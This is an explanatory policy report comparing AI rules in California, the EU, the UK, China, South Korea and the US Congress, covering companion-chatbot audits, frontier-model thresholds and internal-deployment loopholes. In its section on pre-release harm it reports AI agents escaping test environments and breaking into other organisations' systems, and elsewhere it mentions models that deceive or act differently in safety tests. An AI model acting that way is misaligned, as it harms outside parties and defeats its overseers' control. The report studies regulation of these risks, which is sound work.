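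The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations contain real signs of suicidal thoughts, and that the chatbot's detector catches 90% of them but wrongly reacts to 1% of the other conversations. The operator would report 10,890 referrals without separating the 900 justified ones from the 9,990 mistaken ones. If the operator then halved the false alarms without missing any more real cases, the total would fall by almost half, and a reader might think the chatbot had become less careful. A reader also can't tell from the total whether anyone called the crisis service.

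The California State Assembly analysed an earlier version of the bill that required regular third-party audits. Legislators removed them before passing it.

### Audits return in Adam's Law

On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second chatbot law, SB 1119. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

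Operators must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that asking users their age won't be enough under the state's proposed regulations. Operators that admit children must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and any that test it only with public benchmarks must justify that choice. The law's text, published by CalMatters (2026), also requires measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious or discouraging the child from seeking help. A chatbot may not attempt to diagnose or treat a child unless it is designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device.

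By default, a child can chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. Besides the worry about dependence, a reason for the limits is that safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as OpenAI acknowledged about its own in 2025. A test made up of single questions could therefore miss the most important failures.

If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Lecher reports that operators must alert parents, but under the text they may choose the crisis line instead. If the operator later learns that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

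Most of these duties begin on July 1, 2027. SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's three duties toward users known to be minors: telling them they are talking to an AI, reminding them every three hours to take a break, and taking measures against sexually explicit content. Taken alone, the bill removes them on January 1, 2027, six months before the replacement duties start.

SB 1119 is the only US law that requires independent audits of companion chatbots, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Chatbots already on the market must have their first audit by January 1, 2029, and another every two years after that. An operator also needs an audit before releasing a substantial modification that its own assessment shows to be riskier for children. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, including many of the small firms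 that specialise in companion apps.

The auditor checks whether the operator has suitable policies and follows them, and describes how the operator tested its safeguards. As in Illinois, the auditor has no explicit right to run tests. The operator publishes a high-level summary and sends a fuller one to the attorney general, who can request the report itself "for cause". Legislators wrote two versions of the audit section. The version without its own rules on auditors' independence should apply, leaving those rules to the law creating a registry of AI auditors, which Newsom had signed a day earlier (CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026).

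California requires an outside audit of ChatGPT's protections for children, but it removed the audit requirement from its law on the models behind ChatGPT. A violation of the frontier-model law costs a large developer at most $1 million, while under SB 1119 a negligent violation can cost $5,000 per affected child and an intentional one $15,000. A careless default setting that affected 10,000 children could therefore cost the operator $50 million.

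## Why does the same AI product face different rules in different places?

California's chatbot laws protect children in California, wherever the company behind the chatbot is based. Most product rules likewise apply where a company sells a product or where people use it. A CV-screening tool made in Texas comes under New York City's audit rule when a Manhattan employer uses it, and under the EU's AI Act when an employer in Munich does. The AI Act can also apply to a provider that sells nothing in the EU, if people there use the system's output.

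AI rules also build on older laws about medical devices, discrimination and banking, which already differed between countries. For example, the US exempts some software that advises doctors from medical device law, and the EU has no direct equivalent of that exemption. The same program may therefore need review by a notified body (an independent organization that assesses devices) in Germany but no review in Illinois.

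Governments also disagree about which harms justify checking a product in advance. The EU treats unfair hiring as a threat to fundamental rights and will make providers of hiring tools test for it before sale. American law mostly lets employers use these tools and lets rejected applicants sue. Chinese regulators pay particular attention to what a service tells the public.

Finally, federal systems divide the power to legislate. American states regulate employment, insurance and consumer protection unless Congress overrides them, and Congress has passed no general AI law. Colorado, for example, passed its own AI law and later replaced it. The EU's AI Act applies directly in every member state, so Germany can't replace the Act's hiring rules with its own, though it may give workers extra protection when employers use AI.

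### The EU, the UK, China and South Korea

In the EU, one law covers the CV-screening tool, the triage assistant and the frontier model they are built on, but so far only the rules for the model have started to apply.

The UK leaves AI to the regulators that already oversee each field. Its medicines regulator would probably treat the triage assistant as a medical device, and an applicant unfairly rejected by the CV-screening tool would rely on equality and data-protection law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found no general AI statute in the UK as of July 30, 2026. Of the sixteen British documents it counted, only two were binding law, each limited to one sector. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but only those that companies choose to submit, and it can't order a developer to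 change one.

China regulates generative AI mainly when a service reaches the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. An app that calls a model already on file needs a simpler registration. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content with visible notices and hidden markers in the file's metadata.

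The 2023 measures don't cover organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public. A companion chatbot therefore has to go through this process, while a triage assistant that only a hospital's nurses use probably doesn't, although it may need approval as a medical device. Computing power doesn't trigger the filing, so a small model behind a popular app can face more scrutiny than a far larger one that a company keeps for its own research.

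South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, covers both products and models, as the EU's law does. Its "high-impact" category includes AI for medical devices, hiring and loan decisions, so both example products could fall into it. Providers of high-impact AI must manage risks, arrange human oversight and be able to explain results as far as technically possible. A separate duty to assess and reduce risks applies above 10^26 operations of computing power, a threshold set by government decree that matches the one in the American state laws.

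The Korean law is much less strict than the EU's, however. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. Schwab and colleagues also found that neither the act nor its decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. Korea's financial supervisor asks financial firms to report AI incidents that could threaten the wider system, even before any harm occurs, but its guidelines are voluntary.

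### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most countries have to govern models that foreign companies trained. Schwab and colleagues mapped how twenty "AI middle powers" do this. These are jurisdictions that matter as markets or rule-makers but had no developer with a model above California's threshold. The twenty included the EU as well as France and Germany.

Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites, using the same search terms throughout. They counted a document (an "instrument") if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it addressed a risk specific to such models. They then extracted provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a completed search on one of these subjects found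 nothing, they recorded an absence. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

Schwab and colleagues found 101 instruments containing 382 provisions, only 22% of which were in binding law. Twenty-five of the instruments each cover a single sector, and together they contain 97 of the provisions. All 25 come from ten jurisdictions: Australia, Brazil, France, India, Israel, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. The other ten jurisdictions have no sectoral instrument: Canada, Chile, the EU, Germany, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa and Switzerland. Schwab and colleagues say these ten rely on general AI instruments alone, but that can't be right for South Africa, where they found no instrument of any kind.

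The count shows only where sector authorities have specifically addressed general-purpose AI models. A jurisdiction listed under "no sectoral instrument" may still have sector laws that apply to AI. The EU is on that list even though its Medical Device Regulation covers the triage assistant, because the regulation wasn't written about general-purpose AI.

Sectoral rules often get their force from a regulator's existing relationship with companies. All five instruments on financial services are guidance, recommendations or similar "soft law", yet Schwab and colleagues class 15 of the 21 provisions in them as enforceable. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect to be asked about it at their next meeting. But the guidance has limited reach, because a financial supervisor usually has no authority over the company that trained the bank's model. Only four of the 97 sectoral provisions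 call for evaluating a model itself, and none of those four is enforceable.

The researchers chose the sample for the mapping, so its proportions don't describe the world as a whole. They also took some of their categories from the EU's AI Act, which makes the EU look more complete. They lacked strong readers of German and Korean and relied on AI-assisted translation with checks. The mapping counts what documents require and doesn't measure whether anyone complies.

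### Who should make the rules in the United States?

In the United States, federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions.

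President Trump then tried to achieve part of this without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considers onerous. He also asked for draft legislation to preempt conflicting state laws, with exceptions that included child safety. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration still has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or persuade Congress to pass a statute that overrides it.

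In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have barred states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, while still letting them regulate use and deployment. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft does not distinguish between "federalizing" a state law and preempting it. Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

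Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026). It would preempt state laws on disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting, rather than laws on development in general. States could impose no "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). They could still regulate deployment and use, protect minors and apply their general laws. California's training-data law would probably survive this version because it doesn't concern catastrophic risk.

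The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean that laws already in force are exempt, but the summary also names the three existing state frontier laws as the clause's targets. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, describes it as taking precedence over new state laws. The correct reading could determine whether Illinois's audits start in 2028 as planned.

### The audits in the FRONTIER Act

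The bill has two kinds of outside check. A "large" frontier developer would need a yearly independent audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A developer is large if, over the previous 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The hypothetical developer from the discussion of state laws, with $300 million in annual revenue, would be too small for an Illinois audit but would need a federal one if it had spent the $1 billion.

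The biggest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also have to retain a federally licensed verification organisation. It would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is more ambitious than checking whether a company keeps its own promises, and much harder, because there is no agreed way to weigh a benefit such as faster drug research against a small chance of a pandemic.

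An organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That gives it a reason to be strict that Illinois auditors don't have. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable if the Secretary made a new finding.

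The emergency power would also restrict the government. Federal officials could limit a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure, with written reasons and eventual court review. If the bill had been law in June 2026, Anthropic could have asked a court whether the export controls on its models were an attempt to bypass this procedure. The government could have answered that it was acting on some other ground, an argument the bill leaves open.

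### The Senate draft and the November elections

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) relays a report that an Anthropic researcher's resignation prompted much of the effort. The draft would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that the draft would also override state AI laws and that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

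Congress passed none of these proposals before the November elections, in which Democrats won both houses. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page still listed the bill as referred to committee in September. Unless the outgoing Congress passes it before early January, the bill lapses and a member has to reintroduce it.

The new majority will still need President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to pass a law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favour light rules. Democrats could instead accept some preemption, which the president wants, in return for stricter duties on developers. The FRONTIER Act is already roughly such a bargain.

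### Would a companion-chatbot law survive?

Adam's Law, the Californian law on children and chatbots, limits how long children can chat and requires safeguards against simulated romance. It also requires operators to assess risks before release and undergo audits.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Effect on Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Most laws that limit or regulate AI models, systems or automated decisions | Probably blocked for ten years |
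| Great American AI Act draft | Laws that specifically regulate model development | Time limits survive; duties affecting training or testing are uncertain |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Survives |
| Senate draft | Not known in detail | Can't be judged without a text |

The Great American AI Act draft creates the hardest case. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that under it, a law on how companies offer chatbots would be fairly safe, but one requiring changes to training, testing or design before release might not be. Adam's Law imposes both kinds of requirement.

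California's required safeguard against simulated romance with a child might bind a small company but end up in court when the state applied it to OpenAI. A small company that runs a companion app on somebody else's model would probably comply by adding a system prompt and a filter, and would have a good argument that it isn't developing a model. OpenAI might comply by retraining the model behind ChatGPT. It could then argue that California was regulating model development, even though the law doesn't require retraining.

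The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem because it draws its line by type of harm. It covers catastrophic harm, which it defines much as the state frontier laws do. A chatbot that encourages a child to self-harm does terrible damage, but not damage that meets this definition. The bill therefore doesn't cover the audits in Adam's Law, even though they are outside audits of an AI company. It also expressly preserves laws protecting minors.

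At least one group changed its position because of this narrowing. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy organisation, opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill, according to a press release on Capitol Releases.

### One national rule or many state rules?

The sponsors argue that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. This argument has some force for frontier models. A developer can't sensibly train one model for New York and another for California, so the strictest state could in effect set the rules for the whole country, including for people who never voted for its legislators. Judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon also takes expertise, and sometimes secret information, that the federal government has and most states don't.

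But the state frontier laws that the FRONTIER Act would replace still differ little. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that the three laws have the same basic parts. Where their deadlines differ, a developer can meet the shortest. Rules on hiring differ far more. New York City requires an audit, Illinois bans discriminatory results and Colorado will offer human review. The FRONTIER Act would leave those differences in place. Its sponsors can reply that they want to act before the frontier laws diverge, which the pending New York bill on accredited verifiers suggests could happen.

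The main argument for letting states differ is that they can act while Congress doesn't, and can try out different rules. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft would turn the existing minimum into "a federal ceiling", Roll Call reports. The FRONTIER Act is good evidence that state experiments are valuable, because its annual audit closely follows the clause that Illinois took from New York's first draft. But the bill would stop states from trying the next version of that clause.

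On balance, the case for one national rule is stronger for frontier models than for products, provided that rule is at least as strict as the state laws it replaces. The FRONTIER Act would be stricter than those laws in some respects. It would make the theft of a model's weights reportable even if nobody is hurt. Its fines of up to $1 million per violation would accrue daily, so a developer that went 100 days without a required framework could owe $100 million.

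### Consumer law and model developers

A developer can also be investigated under laws that don't mention AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a 1938 ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and sent similar demands to people at other AI companies.

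The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices regardless of computing power or a product's intended purpose. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. If a developer tells customers that it tests every model for a certain danger and then skips the test, the statement could be deceptive even if no AI law requires the test.

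Consumer law is a useful backstop but a poor substitute for either kind of AI rule. The FTC usually acts after a company has made a claim or caused an injury, and it generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the basic ban. The inquiries have so far produced no public finding that either company broke the law, but Anthropic told investors that the investigation might bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

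### Why frontier rules converge more easily

Few companies train frontier models, and they sell much the same model everywhere. Stan writes that Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois were therefore regulating the same few companies, and could copy each other's definitions almost word for word. By contrast, a legislator who copies a hiring law has to adapt it to local employment law and courts, and to thousands of employers.

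A developer that sells the same model everywhere can still face different rules in different places. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views of the EU's influence. On one view, a developer can keep the model identical and vary only the paperwork, giving European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum. On the other, the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so a company that signs the Code will follow them worldwide rather than maintain separate versions. The first view seems right about documentation, and the second about safety measures. If a developer fixes a dangerous weakness to satisfy the AI Office, users in Illinois also get the safer model, but Illinois officials don't get the report that the AI Office received.

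Governments also disagree about which models and risks to cover. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American and Korean ones, and its Code covers harmful manipulation, which the American state laws don't list. South Korea's act names no catastrophic risks. Schwab and colleagues found four incompatible ways of addressing loss of control: Emirati principles forbid AI to autonomously hurt or deceive people, New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a working off switch, India wants human approval for critical actions, and the EU's Code specifies when developers should not proceed.

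Binding duties to test are rarer still. The paper's summary says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes one on a model's developer, but its detailed findings also list an article of South Korea's act.

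## Why not regulate only the model, or only its use?

Two sets of AI rules mean more paperwork for companies and more disputes about which regulator is responsible. Some writers would therefore rely mainly on one kind of rule, but they disagree about whether it should govern how people use AI, the models themselves, or the companies that develop the models. Few of them want to abolish the other kinds completely.

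### The case for regulating uses

In 2026, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published one version of the argument for regulating use, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*. The argument usually has three premises: the harm a model does depends on context, small models can do serious harm, and rules on models burden harmless uses.

*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) defends the first premise by comparing experienced drivers who take large pickup trucks down a narrow street at 10 mph with teenagers who race small Fiats at 90 mph. The Fiats are more dangerous despite having less power, and the same speed limits apply to both. The comparison is right about speeding, but governments regulate vehicles as well as drivers. A Fiat needs working brakes whoever drives it, so the example supports having both kinds of rules.

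Frazier and Reddie's technical example is more convincing. A model that learned medicine mostly from English-language literature from North American hospitals may do badly on records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa, where the language and medical setting differ from its training data. Nobody could predict this from the amount of computing power used in training. They would have developers disclose where their data came from and which uses it suits, and have auditors check the resulting ratings. But usually only the developer has that information, so even a rule that starts from the use may have to put a duty on the developer.

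The second premise is true. A small model that screens applicants for thousands of employers can do more damage than a much larger one that stays in a laboratory. Bias and invented facts also occur in models far below the thresholds in frontier laws. Frontier-model rules therefore can't replace product rules. But product rules may not be enough on their own, because the largest models may bring other dangers.

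The third premise depends on how legislators write the rule. A rule for all general-purpose models would cover even an image model that someone adapts to recommend clothes, an example given by Tech Policy Press. a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, argues that rules on development would make it harder for small companies to build models without making a criminal who uses AI for fraud any more liable. The firm has a financial interest in opposing such rules, but its point about small companies is reasonable if a rule covers every developer. It is a weak objection to the American state frontier laws, because their full duties apply only to companies with very high revenue.

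Rules on use can be a heavy burden too. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) examines HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. The bill would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect access to jobs, loans and other services. It defined a decision so broadly that a company advertising a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the ad. A narrower definition would solve much of this problem. Still, the bill shows that rules on use are not always lighter, especially since far more companies use AI than train frontier models.

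### The case for regulating models

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for regulating models. They argued that safety checks have to begin before release because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers find it hard to stop people misusing a released model, and capabilities can spread quickly if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them. They proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators and possibly licences.

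Product rules don't address the third problem well. Suppose someone downloads a capable model, removes its safeguards and uses it to plan the release of a pathogen. This person sells no product, declares no intended purpose and hires no auditor, so none of the checks on the triage assistant or the CV-screening tool apply. Planning such an attack is a crime, but the threat of prison doesn't deter everyone, and prosecuting someone after an attack can't protect its victims.

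a16z replies with a comparison to hammers. The law punishes people who use a hammer to hurt someone and doesn't dictate how companies make hammers. That works for tools that can hurt only a few people at a time. For explosives and dangerous pathogens, governments also control who may make or hold them. Whether a frontier model is more like a hammer or an explosive depends on what it enables a malicious user to do, and somebody has to test the model to find out.

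Product rules also rely on users to notice faults. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that users can do little to detect a model's tendency to deceive, and may be the people it deceives. A hospital can compare triage scores with patients' outcomes, but it has no practical way to find out whether the model behaves differently in safety tests than in use.

However, the first of the three problems also weakens the case for regulating models. If a capability surprises the developer, it will probably surprise a regulator who relies on the developer's tests. Users may discover it months after release, with better prompts or new tools. This is why Anderljung and colleagues also recommended monitoring models after release. National rules on models can't stop a developer in another country from publishing the weights of an equally capable model. They may only delay the spread of a dangerous capability,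 though a delay could give hospitals and software companies time to prepare.

### The case for regulating developers

Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argue that frontier rules should apply to large developers as companies, because some of the risk comes from a company's conduct and not from any one model. A developer might guard a secret training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and uses it to build a dangerous model. Or it might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems.

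A company's models can also be more dangerous together than on their own. Suppose a developer has a very capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own safety test, but together they could help someone make a weapon. Testing each model separately could miss this risk.

To show why the company matters, Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug makers. A pill that has left the factory doesn't usually become riskier because of something the manufacturer does later, but a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's controls fail. They consider frontier AI more like banking, because its safety depends on what the developer keeps doing. The comparison is convincing for models that developers run on their own servers, but less so for a model whose weights the developer has published, because the developer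 can no longer monitor or change the copies.

Applying duties to companies also avoids arguments about when an updated model is a new one. A developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found in its models, and report major decisions in between. The FDA approves planned updates to medical devices in advance, but a frontier developer can't list capabilities it doesn't expect.

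As an illustration, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. The FRONTIER Act sets a similar spending test. The state frontier laws apply based on a model's computing power, but several of their duties concern the company's conduct.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two objections to their own proposal. The first is that a developer could divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the spending limit. Banking law already deals with such tricks by looking at who controls the companies, and with so few frontier developers, evasion would be easy to spot. The second, more serious objection is that if dangerous capabilities become cheap to develop, companies far below the limit could build dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They maintain that the largest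 developers would still need special rules, which seems right, but those rules would cover a shrinking share of the danger.

### Harm before anything is on sale

Product rules can't cover everything, mainly because they usually begin when a company places a product on the market or someone first puts it to use. That timing makes sense for the triage assistant, which can't misjudge a patient before a hospital uses it. But a frontier model can do harm earlier, because developers connect models to tools and computer networks during tests and use unreleased models in their own work. Before there is a product, there is also no intended purpose to assess under a product rule.

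In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations by early December, though its spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

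It is unclear whether the AI Act applied to these tests. The Act has rules for frontier models, but its legislators wrote them in the language of product law. In Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori describes the Act as "product legislation" built around concepts such as "placing on the market". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market or goes into service.

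Under the EU's adopted text of the same article, the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data. If an agent broke into another company's server, it would be acting in the real world, but its developer could answer that it planned no such trial and that the agent left the laboratory by accident.

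The Commission told Soares that the duties for advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the first large training run. If the developer later sells the model, those duties could cover how it ran earlier tests. The argument is weaker if the developer never sells it. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI found an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in one of the incidents.

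There is another way to bring unreleased models under the Act. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out the steps:

1. Putting an AI system into service includes supplying it for one's own use in the EU.
2. Under Recital 97, a developer that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market.
3. A developer whose staff use an unreleased model as a coding agent may therefore have all the duties of a provider.

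Each step leaves room for dispute. A developer could argue that only its American staff used the agent, so there was no use in the EU. Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes, if these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that helps build the company's next product probably wouldn't qualify, but one that sorts staff holiday requests might.

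Article 2(6) separately exempts AI developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, because Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately and EU chemicals law makes a similar distinction. A company that trains models to sell them would struggle to show that science was its only purpose.

Pistillo concludes that the Act generally covers internal use but arguably not the testing before it. On this reading, the Act would cover an agent that staff use every day but might not cover one that escapes during its first safety test, when the developer knows least about it.

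The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use, including tests like these, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, argued that the exemption can't create a "regulatory black hole" when an agent leaves a controlled environment. A court might accept that argument based on the Act's purpose, but a company facing a large fine could fairly ask where the text supports it.

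The uncertainty extends to incident reports. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that one of the summer's incidents was reportable under the Act, but that future ones may not be. Penalties are also a problem, because a model can't be removed from the EU market if it was never on it.

Legislators can avoid much of this dispute by stating in the law that it covers internal use, as California's legislators did. But even California may not require a report of a break-in that hurts nobody.

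### A model can pass its safety tests and still misjudge a patient

Even if a developer shows convincingly that its model gives no useful help with weapons and stays inside its test environment, a triage assistant built on it could rank a stroke patient as non-urgent because it misread a nurse's abbreviation.

A safeguard could even cause a mistake. Suppose the developer trains the model to refuse questions about highly toxic chemicals. A farm worker then arrives at the hospital after breathing in a pesticide, the nurse types its name, and the assistant refuses to give a score. The safeguard that makes the model less useful to a poisoner also makes the product less safe for this patient. To find this fault, someone has to test the assistant on realistic emergency cases.

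A commentary in Fortune (2026) calls it "practically impossible" to predict everything a system might do with every tool and in every context, since some of the tools don't exist when the system is tested. It therefore recommends evaluating AI continuously in real use instead of certifying it once. This is good advice for the triage assistant, whose errors a hospital can record and correct, but not for help with biological weapons, because the first error might kill thousands of people.

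### Does computing power pick out the right models?

The frontier laws in the EU and the American states all use training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, as a threshold. Developers can estimate this number before training begins, and regulators can check it against company records. Models with more training compute have tended to be more capable. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but it could apply only after somebody had found them. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would give developers a reason not to look for them.

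In the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert group convened by the state's governor considered training compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on a model's cost, but recommended combining it with other measures for most purposes. The group was sceptical of thresholds based on general features of a company, such as its number of employees. This doesn't directly contradict Ball and Ramakrishnan, because they would count spending on advanced AI, and a company with few employees could still spend heavily on it.

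The main technical criticism is that a model can become more capable without more training. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that gave better answers when it had more time to work on a question. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini was almost certainly below the threshold in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed.

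Suppose a developer trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. That takes about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the EU's threshold. The developer then lets the model write 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, instead of 1,000. Each answer now takes roughly a hundred times as much computing power, and the model may solve much harder problems. The training compute stays the same, as it also would if the developer set a thousand copies to work on one task.

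It can also be hard to decide which operations to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask about work that a developer repeats after a failed run, and about synthetic data, which one model generates to train another. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations in its main training run, 1 × 10^25 to repeat lost work and 1 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data. The total is below the American states' threshold if only the main run counts, but above it, at 1.05 × 10^26, if all three count. Two states with the same threshold could therefore treat the model differently.

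A fixed threshold also becomes outdated in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross it with models that are no longer near the frontier, and regulators will have less time for the most capable ones. As training methods improve, other developers may build models with dangerous capabilities without crossing it. Raising the threshold would ease the first problem but worsen the second.

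These criticisms show that training compute is a poor measure of danger. But the laws use it mainly to decide which developers have to look for danger, and a rough measure can be good enough for that. A threshold that covers a harmless model leads to some unnecessary tests and paperwork, while one that misses a dangerous model may leave it unchecked. A fairly low threshold therefore makes sense as long as the first duties are light. Even Frazier and Reddie accept that compute could trigger a closer look at a model's data and intended uses.

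Regulators also need a way to deal with dangerous models below the threshold. The European Commission can designate such a model individually. California's law gives regulators no similar power, so it would not cover a small model that turned out to be dangerous unless legislators changed the definition.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. Researchers can compare models' training compute with their results on tests for dangerous capabilities, to see whether the link is weakening. They can also measure how long small, cheap models take to match frontier models. A short delay would count against rules that cover only the largest developers. The incidents in 2026 already showed that models can harm outsiders before release, but how often this will happen and how serious the harm will be are still uncertain.

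Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose a safety check costs a developer $5 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 10,000. On average, it prevents $10 million of damage a year, so it is worth doing for society. But a company worth $20 billion can't lose more than that, however large the disaster. The check saves the company only $2 million a year on average, so a company that cared only about its own losses would skip it. The threat of a lawsuit wouldn't change this, because the company couldn't pay for the whole disaster.

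A rule on models or developers would make the developer pay for the check, which might raise prices for its customers. Relying only on rules about use would leave most of that risk with the public and put more of the compliance costs on hospitals, employers and the small companies that sell to them. a16z worries most about costs to small developers, while Anderljung and colleagues worry most about risks to public safety. Better data could change the estimate of 1 in 10,000, but it can't settle whether the public should bear the other $8 million of expected damage each year so that developers can release models sooner and more cheaply.

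## Who answers for a product built on another company's model?

The triage company sells an assistant whose underlying model it did not build and can't fully inspect. The EU's AI Act still requires the company to show that the whole assistant is accurate, robust and secure. The model's developer holds some of the evidence, so the company depends on what the developer is required to share.

### What must the developer hand over?

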